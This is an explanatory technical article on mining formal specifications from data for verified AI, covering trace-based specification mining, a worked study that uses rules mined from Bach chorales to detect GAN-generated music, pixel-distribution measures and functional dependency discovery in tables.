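# Mining formal specifications from data and using them in verified AI

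## Why Verified AI needs specifications learned from data

A formal specification is a precise statement about data or behaviour that a computer can check. The check returns true or false, or a score for how badly a case breaks the statement. Specification mining means learning such statements from examples instead of writing them by hand. Each learned statement is called a mined rule, and a case that breaks one is called a violation.

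Software engineers began mining specifications to save labour, since programmers rarely want to write them. Machine learning has added another reason, because neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples) now do many tasks that nobody knows how to write a specification for.

Even specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar for specification researchers at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. Some participants used the word to mean a description of how a program should behave, while others thought that nearly any software artefact, including code, could count. Verification needs the narrower sense because a verifier is itself a program and needs a statement that it can evaluate.

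### What a verifier needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification. It takes three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ. The verifier checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. It returns either yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ.

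Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, give a short server program as an example. The program gets a socket (an endpoint for network connections) from the operating system, attaches it to an address and listens. In a loop, it then accepts a client, reads what the client sends, writes a reply and closes the client's connection. After the loop, it closes the socket. But one line inside the loop makes the program return immediately if a certain condition holds.

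Here S is the program, E is a model of the operating system and of clients that may connect and send anything, and Φ is "the program closes every socket that it opens". The verifier explores every path and finds a counterexample to Φ, a run in which the program opens the socket, serves a client, meets the condition and returns with the socket still open. A tester could miss this bug for years if the condition is rarely true. Wing (2020) argues in *Trustworthy AI* that the advantage of verification is that a proof covers all inputs at once, whereas trying them one by one would never finish.

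Verification requires a specification, Φ. A verifier that has no rule about closing sockets will not flag a program that leaves them open. Writing such rules by hand is slow and error-prone, and Neider and Roy (2025) describe the supply of specifications as a major bottleneck for the field in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*.

### Verified AI and its five challenges

Verified AI is the goal of designing AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematically stated requirements. The definition comes from Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that first appeared in July 2016 and that its authors later revised. They ask what happens to S, E and Φ when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data, and they find five challenges:

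1. In city traffic at rush hour it may be impossible even to name all the variables of the environment, and a model of E that allows for every conceivable behaviour produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful.
2. Somebody has to state, in a form that a computer can check, what a learned component should and should not do.
3. A learned component is hard to model as S, because it can have thousands of parameters or far more and may go on changing as new data arrive.
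4. The solvers and test generators behind verification have to handle much larger problems, produce realistic test data and give answers in numbers as well as in yes or no.
5. Ideally the design process would itself yield components that meet their specifications, and for systems that learn no such process exists yet.

The second challenge is the reason for mining specifications. The paper's example is a module in an autonomous vehicle that distinguishes humans from other objects. Φ could state that for every image that shows a person, the module outputs "person". A verifier can check the module's output but not whether the image shows a person, because "shows a person" has no definition in terms of pixels. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, with three values of 256 levels each per pixel, so nobody can list the ones that show a person. A formula that picked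 them out correctly would already be the perfect recogniser that the engineers had set out to build. A hand-coded recogniser would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the task.

Some properties of such a module are easy to write down. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey them, and the best known is robustness: a small change to an input should not flip the answer. For a network f, an image x and a change δ, let μ(δ) measure the size of the change, β be a limit on that size and T(x) be the set of wrong answers for x. The property is then

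μ(δ) < β ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T(x).

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the three-part scheme well: the network is the system, an adversary who alters the inputs is the environment, and robustness is the specification. But the formula requires someone to have already labelled x, and it does not cover images far from every labelled one. Another limitation, noted in the 2018 survey, is that not all misclassifications matter equally for the car.

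At the Dagstuhl seminar, Ekaterina Komendantskaya described the "missing spec" problem, which is that learned components come from numerical optimisation and have no clear specification. She noted exceptions. Engineers who know a critical distance to an obstacle, or a critical dose of a drug, can write a meaningful safety rule for the network that controls the brake or the pump. Matthew Dwyer's talk covered the harder case of components that take in raw images or lidar (distance measurements by laser), where it is hard to state formally even which inputs a rule applies to.

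### The proposal of a "likely specification"

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry think it may be unnecessary to specify the learned component formally, and that engineers should specify the whole system instead. For the car, Φ would then require that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from every other object exceeds some minimum. This property is precise and does not refer to pedestrians, pixels or neural networks.

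That still leaves engineers without a specification for testing the recogniser on its own. The paper argues that this specification need not be exact. A "likely specification" could suffice, and the paper suggests mining it from observed behaviour and other artefacts. It cites, among other work, Michael Ernst's thesis on discovering "likely program invariants", which are relations between a program's variables that held in every run Ernst observed.

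A likely specification can be quite useful in testing, even if it is slightly wrong. A test built on a slightly wrong mined rule wastes an engineer's time or overlooks a fault, but the requirement on the whole car still applies. Errors matter more in proofs, because a proof that a network obeys a faulty rule is valid but establishes the wrong thing. Specifying only the whole system also has a drawback. Large systems are too big to verify in one piece, so verifiers usually check each part against its own specification and then combine the results. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges this problem. It describes constraints on a network's inputs, derived from the requirement on the car, as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. Verifiers therefore still need component-level rules and a way to obtain them.

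### Mining rules from program runs

The term "specification mining" goes back to a 2002 paper by Ammons and colleagues, who wanted to find the rules for using a programming interface, such as the set of calls through which programs handle sockets. They assumed that a working program has passed some tests and therefore mostly uses the interface properly. On their project page, *Specification Mining*, they summarized this as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

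Their tool works from traces, which are logs of the calls a program makes while it runs. A trace records only what the program did, which is usually correct, whereas source code contains both correct and faulty paths without marking which are faulty. Even the faulty server produces correct traces as long as the condition that leads to its faulty path stays false.

The tool first records each call with its arguments and results. In one trace, the operating system assigns 7 to the main socket and 8 and 10 to two client connections. The tool then links every call that produces a value to the later calls that use it, relying on an expert's list of the arguments that matter. Next, it extracts small groups of linked calls and replaces the numbers with names, so that the calls on connections 8 and 10 look identical. Finally, a learning algorithm fits a state machine to these groups, with a frequency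 on each transition, and the tool deletes the rare transitions. For sockets, the resulting rule is to create x, bind x, listen on x, and accept a connection y from x, then read and write on y any number of times, close y, and either accept again or close x. A verifier can use this rule to find the missing close in the program that supplied the traces.

The learner uses frequencies because, as the logician E Mark Gold proved, no learner can reliably identify a regular language (the set of sequences that some finite state machine accepts) from correct examples alone. Any finite list of examples from an infinite set is also a list of examples from some finite set, and the learner has no basis for preferring one set to the other. Probabilities provide that basis and also let the learner discount the occasional bug. The probabilistic version of the problem still has no efficient solution in general,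 so the learner uses a greedy algorithm, which has no guarantee of success but gave compact rules in practice.

Their experiment with X11, the windowing system of Unix computers, cast some doubt on the maxim. They tested a written rule for copy and paste, which says that a program claiming ownership of the selected text must pass on the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the miner on all their programs together, it failed to find the rule because several traces broke it. They then fed in sixteen programs one at a time, and an expert inspected each trace that did not fit the rule learned so far. The final state machine had six states and nine transitions and matched the written rule closely, and the expert could skip four of the sixteen traces. Five programs violated the rule. Two of them had bugs, and the other three were using the mechanism legitimately for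 a purpose that the manual's writers had not foreseen.

The test covered only a few programs, but almost a third of them broke a published rule, and most of the violations were harmless. Frequency was a useful hint here, and the expert did the remaining work.

### From programs to datasets

A miner can take a similar approach to a table of flights, a set of scores or a collection of photographs, but without much of what supported the 2002 experiment.

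When a rule is mined from data, there is no program to inspect. The X11 expert could rerun a client, look at the calls that led to a violation and compare the mined rule with a manual. A table of flights, however, depends on airlines, weather and data-entry clerks. A person who knows the subject can still judge whether a rule makes sense, but usually has no written standard to compare it with.

Negative examples are usually missing too. The standard mining problem is to find a formula φ that is satisfied by every trace in a set P of positive examples and by no trace in a set N of negative examples. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) still states the problem this way, for a class of formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. But a dataset of real flights contains no labeled examples of impossible flights. Neider and Roy point out that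 in areas such as autonomous driving and medical devices, collecting negative examples may be infeasible or may put people at risk.

With P alone the problem becomes ill-posed. One common measure of a formula's error is the share of examples that it misclassifies:

loss(φ) = (members of P that break φ + members of N that satisfy φ) / (|P| + |N|).

If N is empty, only the first term remains, and the formula "true", which everything satisfies, gets the best possible score, zero. It is also the shortest formula, so a search for the simplest consistent rule always returns it. At the other extreme, a formula that lists the known examples also scores zero but rejects everything new. Useful rules lie between the two, such as "arrival minus departure equals duration, within five minutes" for flights, which excludes a great deal without naming any particular flight. One remedy that Neider and Roy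 describe is to cap the formula's length and look for a strongest formula within that cap. Every positive example must satisfy it, and no other formula within the cap that also fits the examples may imply it. Every miner that learns from genuine data alone needs some such preference for tight rules, and the preference chosen affects which rules it finds.

The maxim is also harder to apply to datasets, because programs that people use have been through some debugging and datasets often have not. Suppose that every photograph of a pedestrian in a training set was taken on a sunny afternoon. The rule "pictures of pedestrians are bright" would hold throughout the set, but it would be an absurd requirement for a car. A dataset also reflects its collectors' habits and mistakes, and its rarest entries may be correct, like the three unusual X11 programs. A mined rule therefore describes the data,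 and it becomes a requirement only when somebody has a reason to endorse it.

### Available data and unseen data

Wing reformulates the verification problem to include data. The traditional form is E, M ⊨ P, where E is the environment, M is the system and P is the property. For a learned model M, she proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data. D consists of the available data, which developers already have, and the unseen data, on which the model will have to work later.

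Training data are the part of the available data from which the model learns. In mining, held-out data are real data that are kept from the miner and used afterwards to test its rules. An out-of-distribution input is an unseen input from a different source or population than the training data, such as a snowy street for a network trained only on dry ones. A generative model is a program that learns from examples to make new items resembling them, such as images, melodies or rows of a table. Synthetic data are items made by such a model rather than recorded from the world.

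Being out of distribution is different from being synthetic. The snowy street is out of distribution but real, while a good generative model may produce synthetic dry streets that match the training data in most respects. A detector for either kind can count violations of mined rules. Either detector may also flag genuine, in-distribution items, and the share of these that it flags is its false alarm rate.

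Wing also sees a circularity, because verifying a model on unseen data requires assumptions about those data, and they may be the same assumptions used to build the model. To justify trusting them, she suggests checking the description of D by separate statistical means, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step. Mined rules suit both suggestions reasonably well, since a person can inspect a short rule and test it independently on held-out data. However, held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so they reveal little about how well a rule will hold if the source changes.

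### Rules about inputs, rules about outputs and rules that link them

For a network that decides on loan applications, "yearly income equals twelve times monthly income" is a rule about inputs. A computer can check it on an application without running the network. "The amount offered lies between 1,000 and 50,000" is a rule about outputs, and "if the applicant's debts exceed five years' income, the network rejects the application" links inputs to outputs.

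The linking rule pairs a precondition with a postcondition: for every input x and output y, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). Some linking rules compare two inputs. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of monotonicity: if one applicant earns more than another and is otherwise identical, the network should not reject the first and accept the second. The survey also counts assumptions about the inputs as specifications, because many theoretical guarantees in machine learning hold only for inputs drawn from the training distribution.

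The source of the examples matters most for linking rules. Rules mined from inputs paired with correct labels are candidates for a requirement, while rules mined from inputs paired with the network's own answers describe the network, including its mistakes. There is some evidence that mined specifications can compete with expert-written ones. *AutoSpec* (2024) presents a system that generates specifications for neural networks from data and evaluates them automatically. In experiments across four domains, its specifications outperformed those defined by experts.

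### The order of the work

Mining rules from data begins with choosing features, the quantities that a rule may mention. For a traffic scene, the positions of the cars, the time of day and the width of the road are better features than pixels, if they can be measured reliably. The miner also needs a rule language, which fixes the form that rules can take, such as sums of columns, orderings of events or implications. It can find only rules that this language can express. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mining Beyond the Bools* that most miners of execution traces still reduce each event to something true or false, so they cannot find rules about the data's values. Their own method learns both how values change and when events occur. On a set of small text-based games, it needed far fewer examples than the methods they compared it with.

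The miner then searches the rule language for statements that the examples satisfy and that are strict enough to rule something out. Testing these rules on held-out data removes those that held only by chance in the original examples.

The remaining rules have several uses. A program can check incoming data against them to flag inputs unlike the training data, or to detect synthetic data by its violations. A verifier can take a linking rule as its Φ and try to prove that a network obeys it. A rule can flag unusual inputs if it holds for nearly all genuine data, but a proof is useful only if someone also wants the rule to hold.

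## A worked case: Bach chorales and generated music

Music is a convenient first example because a score is already a sequence of discrete symbols. In *TequilaGAN*, Valle, Cai and Doshi (2018), of the University of California, Berkeley, mined rules from Bach's chorales, which are hymn settings usually for four or five voices, and counted how often computer-generated music broke them. The type of generator they used is now dated, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Their procedure is still worth following from raw data to verdict because it is short and its weaknesses are common.

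### Rules for blues improvisation

The chorale study grew out of work on programs that improvise. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) formally defined the task as constructing a program that randomly generates sequences accepted by a given state machine, with a specified amount of variety. In the musical version, the sequences must also stay within a set distance of a reference melody. For an early jazz system, the group adapted rules on rhythm and harmony from a textbook and encoded them by hand. That took knowledge of both music and logic, which few composers or logicians have.

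In *Specification Mining for Machine Improvisation with Formal Specifications* (2016), Valle, Donzé and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with rules mined from 20 blues songs. They turned each melody into several parallel sequences, such as the length of each note, the interval from one note to the next, and the distance of each note from the root of the current chord. They then searched each sequence for three patterns of values: *a* followed immediately by *b*; *a* repeated two or more times and then *b*; and *a*, *b*, *a*. The rules allowed only the patterns that occurred in the songs.

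The miner also tightens the rules by dropping any short pattern that occurs only inside a longer one. In the first phrase of Robert Johnson's "Crossroads Blues", for example, the note F always sounds at least twice before the melody drops to D. The rule "D may follow F" would permit F, D, F, D, which is unlike anything in the phrase, so the miner keeps only the longer pattern. A generator then proposes notes by recombining fragments of a reference song, and a controller blocks any note that would break a rule. The supervised improvisations were closer to the training songs, but also rather similar to one another.

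Valle and colleagues then tested the rules on ten songs from another blues book. Of the 975 patterns in those songs, 124 (about 13%) violated the rules. Some violations occurred because the second phrase in several songs repeats the first over a different chord, so notes that fit an E7 chord the first time clash with A7 the second time. Valle and colleagues assumed that a larger training set would have removed such violations, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

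A companion paper, *Learning and Visualizing Music Specifications Using Pattern Graphs* (Valle, Fremont and colleagues), mined separate rules for ten genres and checked each genre against the rules of the others. Similar styles generally broke each other's rules less often, but alternative rock violated the rules of pop rap more than baroque music did. The paper also shows how much a violation rate depends on its denominator. In ten held-out blues songs it counts 70 violations among 355 patterns, which is about 20%, but it reports a ratio of about 0.02 per song because it also divides by the number of songs.

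### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an item, such as an image. The discriminator receives real and generated items and learns to tell them apart. The generator never receives the real items. Instead, the training program adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator more likely to classify its output as real. To find the right adjustment, the program computes a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each weight would change the discriminator's score. This works only if the score responds smoothly to such changes. After training, engineers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator.

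In 2018 researchers mostly judged GANs by looking at grids of sample images. Valle and colleagues suspected that samples could look right and still differ numerically from real data. They tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, speech and chorales, but mined rules only for the chorales.

The technology has advanced since then, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) counts MuseGAN, a popular GAN that composes for several instruments at once, among the older models of its type. Other ways to imitate Bach already existed at the time. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) covers DeepBach, which is built mainly on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. People who took a web questionnaire had significant difficulty telling DeepBach's chorales from Bach's. The 2018 study did not test DeepBach,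 so its result applies to one GAN, not to generated chorales in general.

### From scores to a set of allowed transitions

The researchers converted 389 chorales from MIDI, a file format that stores notes as events, to piano rolls. A piano roll is a grid with a row for each note and a column for each time step, and a cell is on while its note sounds. *Data Hallucination, Falsification and Validation using Generative Models and Formal Methods* (Valle Gomes da Costa, 2018), the doctoral thesis of the study's first author, describes the samples as patches of 64 by 64 cells. There were about 1,000 patches in each of four sets: training data, held-out Bach, GAN output and random noise. For the noise, a program switched each cell on at random, with a probability equal to the average in the training data. The GAN produced values between 0 (off) and 1 (on), so the researchers treated those above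 0.5 as on and the rest as off.

The researchers next chose a feature, chroma, which ignores octaves and records only which of the twelve pitch classes (C, C sharp, D and so on up to B) are sounding. Each time step becomes a vector of twelve bits. A C major chord (C, E and G) becomes 100010010000, whichever octaves the voices sing it in. Valle and colleagues had earlier read such a vector as a single binary number, and the chorale study presumably did the same. That gives 2^12 = 4,096 possible states, including silence.

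The rule language was very simple. Let s_t be the state at time step t, and let T be the set of all pairs (s_t, s_{t+1}) that occur anywhere in the training data. The mined rule is that every transition must belong to T, and the score of a piece x is

violations(x) = the number of steps t for which (s_t, s_{t+1}) ∉ T.

There are about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096) possible transitions. A thousand patches of 64 steps contain at most 63,000 different ones, so the rule allows less than 0.4% of possible transitions. The rule is strict, but unlike a list of the known pieces, it accepts new music that recombines their transitions.

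The choice of chroma determines which mistakes the rule can catch. The vector omits octaves, so a bass line that leaps wildly between them passes if its pitch classes are right. It also omits which voice sings each note and where the beat falls. It does keep absolute pitch, although harmony depends more on how notes relate to the key. A progression that Bach wrote in D major therefore counts as a violation if the training data contain it only in C major. The blues rules avoided part of this problem by measuring notes from the root of the chord. DeepBach instead added transposed copies that fitted the singers' ranges, which turned 352 chorales into 2,503.

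### Counting violations by hand

A small example shows how the count behaves. Suppose that the only chords are C, F and G major, and that the training data are two tiny pieces, C C F G C and C G G C. The first contains the transitions C→C, C→F, F→G and G→C. The second adds C→G and G→G. That makes six allowed transitions out of nine:

| From | To C | To F | To G |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | allowed | allowed | allowed |
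| F | violation | violation | allowed |
| G | allowed | violation | allowed |

A held-out piece by the same composer runs C F F G C. One of its four transitions, F→F, is missing from the table, so the piece scores one violation. The music has no error; the composer held the F chord for two time steps, which neither training piece does. A generated piece, C G F C G, scores two violations, for G→F and F→C.

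Suppose a generator holds C major for five steps but also switches on C sharp in the third. The training data never contained a state with C, C sharp, E and G together, so the steps into and out of it are both violations, and a single wrong cell adds two violations to the total. A high total may therefore come either from bad chord progressions or from stray cells scattered over otherwise good ones.

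### The counts for Bach, the GAN and noise

Valle and colleagues report the four counts in the table below. They don't give the total number of transitions, so exact rates are impossible to compute. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes 1,000 patches with 63 transitions each and counts repeated violations separately.

| Data | Violations | Approximate share of transitions |
|---|---|---|
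| Training chorales | 0 | 0% |
| Held-out chorales | 429 | 0.7% |
| GAN output | 5,029 | 8% |
| Random noise | 58,284 | 93% |

The first row is zero by construction, since the training data define what is allowed. The second row is the baseline for comparison. Bach's held-out music broke the rules 429 times, each time with a transition missing from the training patches. The study did not use available methods for estimating in advance how often unseen transitions will appear. The true figure may also be higher, because the researchers sampled patches at random and do not describe keeping all the patches of one chorale on the same side of the split. If some chorales supplied patches to both sides, the held-out music partly overlapped with the training music.

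Even so, the GAN's count is almost twelve times that of real Bach, which the paper reasonably takes as strong evidence that the two come from different distributions. The paper also says that a trained ear can hear the generated pieces violating Bach's style, but it reports no listening test.

Detection is harder because a detector must classify one piece at a time. The study reports neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, and the violation totals hardly constrain either one. If a detector flags every patch with at least one violation, its false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 43%, because the 429 violations in real Bach could be packed into 7 patches or spread over 429. Similarly, the GAN's 5,029 violations could fall in as few as 80 patches or in every patch, so the detector might catch anywhere from 8% to 100% of the generated patches. The true rates are probably not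 at these extremes, but calculating them would require violation counts for each patch.

### Two rankings of the same digits

The study's other tests compared distributions of numbers instead of mining rules. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers pooled the brightness values, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), of every pixel in 10,000 images. They compared this pool with pools from held-out digits, two GANs and random noise. In the noise images, each pixel was white with probability 0.13 and otherwise black.

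They used two measures. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares cumulative distributions. If F(v) is the share of pixels in one set with brightness v or less, and G(v) is the same share in the other set, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over v of |F(v) − G(v)|.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities of individual values, or of small ranges of values. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

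JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

Both measures are zero for identical distributions, but they rank the digits and the noise in opposite orders:

| Compared with the training digits | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out digits | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| First GAN (least-squares) | 0.81 | 0.014 |
| Second GAN (improved Wasserstein) | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| Random noise | 0.13 | 0.079 |

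By the first measure, noise is much closer to real handwriting than the GANs' legible digits are. The likely reason is the black background. About four fifths of the pixels in MNIST are exactly 0, while a GAN's background pixels are only close to 0, at 0.002 for example. At v = 0, the cumulative share of pixels is therefore about 0.8 for the real data and almost 0 for the GAN, and this gap is the same however small the GAN's error is. The noise avoids the penalty because it consists of exact zeros and ones.

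Ten pixels are enough to reproduce the reversal. Suppose the real set has eight pixels at 0, one at 0.5 and one at 1. The generated set has eight at 0.002, one at 0.5 and one at 1, and the noise has nine at 0 and one at 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.8 for the generated set and 0.1 for the noise. The divergence is computed on bins of width 0.01, which put 0 and 0.002 together. It is therefore zero for the generated set and about 0.04 for the noise, which has no pixel at 0.5.

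The two measures disagreed in the opposite direction on CIFAR10, another standard collection, made up of colour photographs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was 0.011 for GAN images and 0.006 for held-out photographs, a small difference, but the divergences were 0.21 and 0.00005. These photographs have no large block of pixels at a single value, so small shifts barely affect the cumulative curve. But real pixels take only 256 levels, while a GAN's output is continuous, and a fine enough histogram would reveal the difference.

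Significance tests do not help choose between the measures. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same source, was reported as zero even for held-out digits. With 7.84 million pixels in each set, a gap of 0.0007 is significant at the 5% level. Treating neighbouring pixels as independent also makes the test more likely to count a small gap as significant.

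### What a feature can and cannot reveal

The researchers applied both measures to a feature that ignores position. Shuffling the pixels of a digit leaves its brightness distribution unchanged, so no measure computed from that distribution can recognise handwriting. They also tried a feature that depends on position, the spectral centroid, which is the brightness-weighted average row in each column of an image. In random noise this average tends towards the middle row. It showed a similar tendency in the GAN digits, which suggests that they contained faint noise spread evenly over the image.

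Saving the digit as an ordinary image file would also remove much of the gap of 0.8 without changing how the digit looks. Such a file stores only 256 brightness levels, so a background value of 0.002 is rounded to 0. The chorale violations are stronger evidence in this respect, because the researchers counted them after rounding every cell to on or off.

The chorales also show that a musically sensible feature can be weak at distinguishing generated music from Bach. Valle Gomes da Costa compared how long notes last in each set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic against the training data was 0.09 for held-out Bach and 0.22 for the GAN, with p-values of 0.93 and 0.08. At the 5% level, note lengths would not separate the GAN from Bach, whereas the transition counts for the same music differ by a factor of nearly twelve. In his thesis, he also warns that two datasets can agree on a feature without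 having the same distribution, although datasets with the same distribution agree on every feature.

### Why the generated values were smooth

Brightness values in the real digits pile up sharply at 0 and 1, while in the GAN digits their distribution rises towards these peaks in a smooth curve. The researchers first blamed the last layer of the generator, which used a function that approaches its limits without reaching them. Replacing this function with a linear one or a stretched version of the original made the images worse, but the curve stayed smooth. They then suspected the grey pixels in the training digits, but new generators trained on pure black and white digits also produced a smooth curve.

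Valle and colleagues conjecture that the training method may be the cause. Training with gradients requires a generator that responds smoothly to small changes, and such a generator can only approximate a distribution that jumps between isolated values. Their two experiments rule out two simpler explanations but do not test this one directly. A direct test would require comparing these generators with ones trained without gradients.

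The paper's abstract goes further and describes a "universal signature" of GAN samples. Later evidence supports part of this. *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN Classifiers Reveals Correlated Knowledge Gaps* (2023) found that the flaws that give away one GAN's images correlate strongly with those of other GANs of the same kind. But when generators were also trained to fool classifiers trained on earlier GANs, a stronger generator did so easily and produced images with a new set of flaws. An older design, similar to the one used in 2018, could not fool the classifiers and still make good images. A signature shared by today's generators may therefore not be permanent.

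Speech was already a difficult case in 2018. The researchers trained a GAN on spectrograms of telephone conversations, which are images showing a sound's energy at each pitch over time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for the intensities was 0.037 for held-out speech and 0.221 for the GAN. However, the generated speech was slightly closer to the training data by Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.00056) than held-out speech was (0.00080). The spectral centroids of real and generated speech also overlapped considerably. In his thesis, Valle Gomes da Costa declined to confirm that such differences could identify generated speech, because an adversary could easily reduce the one clear gap. The paper's general conclusion that features of this kind "certainly can be used to identify fake samples" is stronger than its speech results warrant.

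### Two forecasts

Valle and colleagues ended by predicting that generators could learn to copy the support of the real data, meaning the set of values that occur in it, such as the 256 levels of a digital image. That would remove the smooth curve between the peaks. They also predicted that defenders could mine rules that are easy to learn from real data but hard to differentiate, so that a generator could not use gradients to learn to satisfy them.

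The chorale rule is already of this second kind. Changing a cell from 0.30 to 0.31 does not change the rounded piano roll, so the number of violations stays the same and the gradient is zero. The count can change only when a cell crosses 0.5, and then it jumps. A training program that tried to reduce the count directly would get no indication of which way to move.

This protects the rule against only one method of attack. An attacker with the transition table can generate many pieces and keep those with the fewest violations, or train on a smooth approximation of the count. The group's blues improviser followed mined rules without a gradient, because its controller blocked notes that would break them.

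## Mining rules from tables

In a table, each row is one data item, such as a flight or a taxpayer, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. The order of the rows usually doesn't matter, so transition rules like those for the chorales do not apply. Rules mined from tables instead set limits on single columns or describe relations between columns.

Value ranges are the easiest rules to mine. The miner reads the table once, records the smallest and largest value in each column, and then flags any later value outside that range. One typing error in the training data, such as an age of 430, can make a range too wide. Ranges also don't capture relationships between columns. A flight that leaves at 09:00, lands at 11:00 and is recorded as lasting ten hours passes every range check as long as some other flight in the training data lasted ten hours.

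Similar rules can specify the format of text columns. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Austrian Post, which requires four-digit postal codes, so "A-1220" breaks the rule. But format rules can't detect that a clerk has confused the cities of Linz and Lienz, since both names are valid. That requires a rule that compares the city with another column.

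### Functional dependencies

A functional dependency is a rule that the value of one column, or several columns together, fixes the value of another. Formally, X → A holds in a table if any two rows that agree on every column in X also agree on column A. A common American example is "ZIP → state". No single row can violate a functional dependency, because a violation takes two rows, such as two with the same ZIP code and different states.

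Plausible dependencies can be wrong. *Functional Dependency Discovery* (Papenbrock, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2015) introduces functional dependencies with the rule that a zip code usually determines the city. Glock and colleagues point out that in Austria neither column determines the other, because the code 4232 covers nine municipalities and Vienna has 23 codes.

To test a candidate dependency X → A, a program can group the rows by their values for X and by their values for A. The dependency holds exactly when every group for X lies inside a group for A. Papenbrock and colleagues use a table of four people: Peter Miller, Thomas Miller, Peter Moore and a second Peter Miller. Grouping the rows by first name gives {1, 3, 4} and {2}, and grouping them by family name gives {1, 2, 4} and {3}. First name does not determine family name, because {1, 3, 4} contains two Millers and a Moore and so fits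 inside neither family-name group. To test a rule with both names on the left-hand side, the program intersects the two groupings, which gives {1, 4}, {2} and {3}.

TANE, a widely used algorithm, tests single columns first, then pairs, then triples. Once it finds that ZIP determines state, it skips every rule for state that adds columns to ZIP, such as "ZIP and surname determine state", which is true but redundant. The remaining rules are minimal, meaning that none would still hold if a column were removed from its left-hand side.

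Skipping helps, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of columns. Any of the m columns can be on the right side of a rule, and any subset of the others on the left, which makes m × 2^(m−1) candidates. That is 5,120 for ten columns, about 10.5 million for twenty and 16 billion for thirty. Papenbrock and colleagues ran seven algorithms with limits of four hours and 100 GB of memory. On a flight dataset with 109 columns and 1,000 rows, a file of only 575 KB, six ran out of time or memory. The seventh, which compares every pair of rows and works out the rules from the columns where they differ, finished in under four minutes. None of the seven could process a protein dataset with 223 columns.

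A faster search would not reduce the number of rules that come out:

| Dataset | Columns | Rows | Minimal dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 14 | 48,842 | 78 |
| Hepatitis (patients) | 20 | 155 | 8,250 |
| Horse (clinical records) | 27 | 368 | 128,726 |
| Flight (routes) | 109 | 1,000 | 982,631 |

The table with the most rows yields the fewest rules. A new row can violate a dependency when paired with an existing row, while adding columns creates more candidate dependencies. The flight data yield almost a thousand rules per row, most of them surely coincidences.

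Chu, Ilyas and Papotti (2013) give an example of such a coincidence in *Discovering Denial Constraints*. In their table of eight tax records, first name determines gender because the only repeated name is Mark, and both Marks are men.

### Dependencies that tolerate errors

Exact mining can also miss true rules. If a clerk types the wrong state in one row, "ZIP → state" disappears from the output. An approximate functional dependency tolerates some violations. One common measure of these violations, found in *A Lightweight Algorithm to Uncover Deep Relationships in Data Tables* (2020), is the smallest share of rows whose deletion would make the rule exact. The user sets a cutoff, such as 5%, and the miner returns every rule whose share is below it.

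Wan and Han (2026), in *Top-k Approximate Functional Dependency Discovery*, argue that no cutoff suits every table, or even every group of columns within one table. The deletion measure also favours left-hand sides with many distinct values, because they leave few rows in each group to disagree. Wan and Han therefore use a measure called μ⁺, which had done well in an earlier comparison of 14 measures. It starts from pdep(A), the probability that two randomly drawn rows agree on A, and pdep(X → A), the same probability for two rows drawn from the same X-group. For n rows with d distinct values of X,

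μ⁺ = max(0, 1 − [(1 − pdep(X → A)) / (1 − pdep(A))] × [(n − 1) / (n − d)]).

The first bracket is the share of disagreement about A that remains once X is known. The second penalizes splitting the table into many small groups.

Suppose a table has ten rows, with columns for ZIP code, state and ticket number. Five rows have one ZIP code, and their state is Arkansas. The other five have a second ZIP code, and their state is Colorado except in one row, which wrongly lists Arkansas. One ticket number occurs twice, in rows with different states, and every other ticket number occurs once.

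| | ZIP → state | Ticket number → state |
|---|---|---|
| Rows to delete | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 − pdep(X → A) | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1 − pdep(A) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| (n − 1) / (n − d) | 9/8 | 9 |
| μ⁺ | 0.625 | 0 |

Unlike the deletion measure, μ⁺ can distinguish a sensible rule with one typing error from a meaningless one. Wan and Han also drop the cutoff and return the k highest-scoring rules, where the user chooses k. In tests on 41 datasets, their optimised search was up to 79 times as fast as their exhaustive version.

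A rule with a high score may not be useful. In the Adult census data, a person's survey weight determines their sex with a score of 0.898, and adding age raises the score to 0.986. A survey weight is the number of people in the population whom one respondent represents. Statisticians calculate it partly from age and sex, so the rule probably describes how they ran the survey rather than anything about the respondents.

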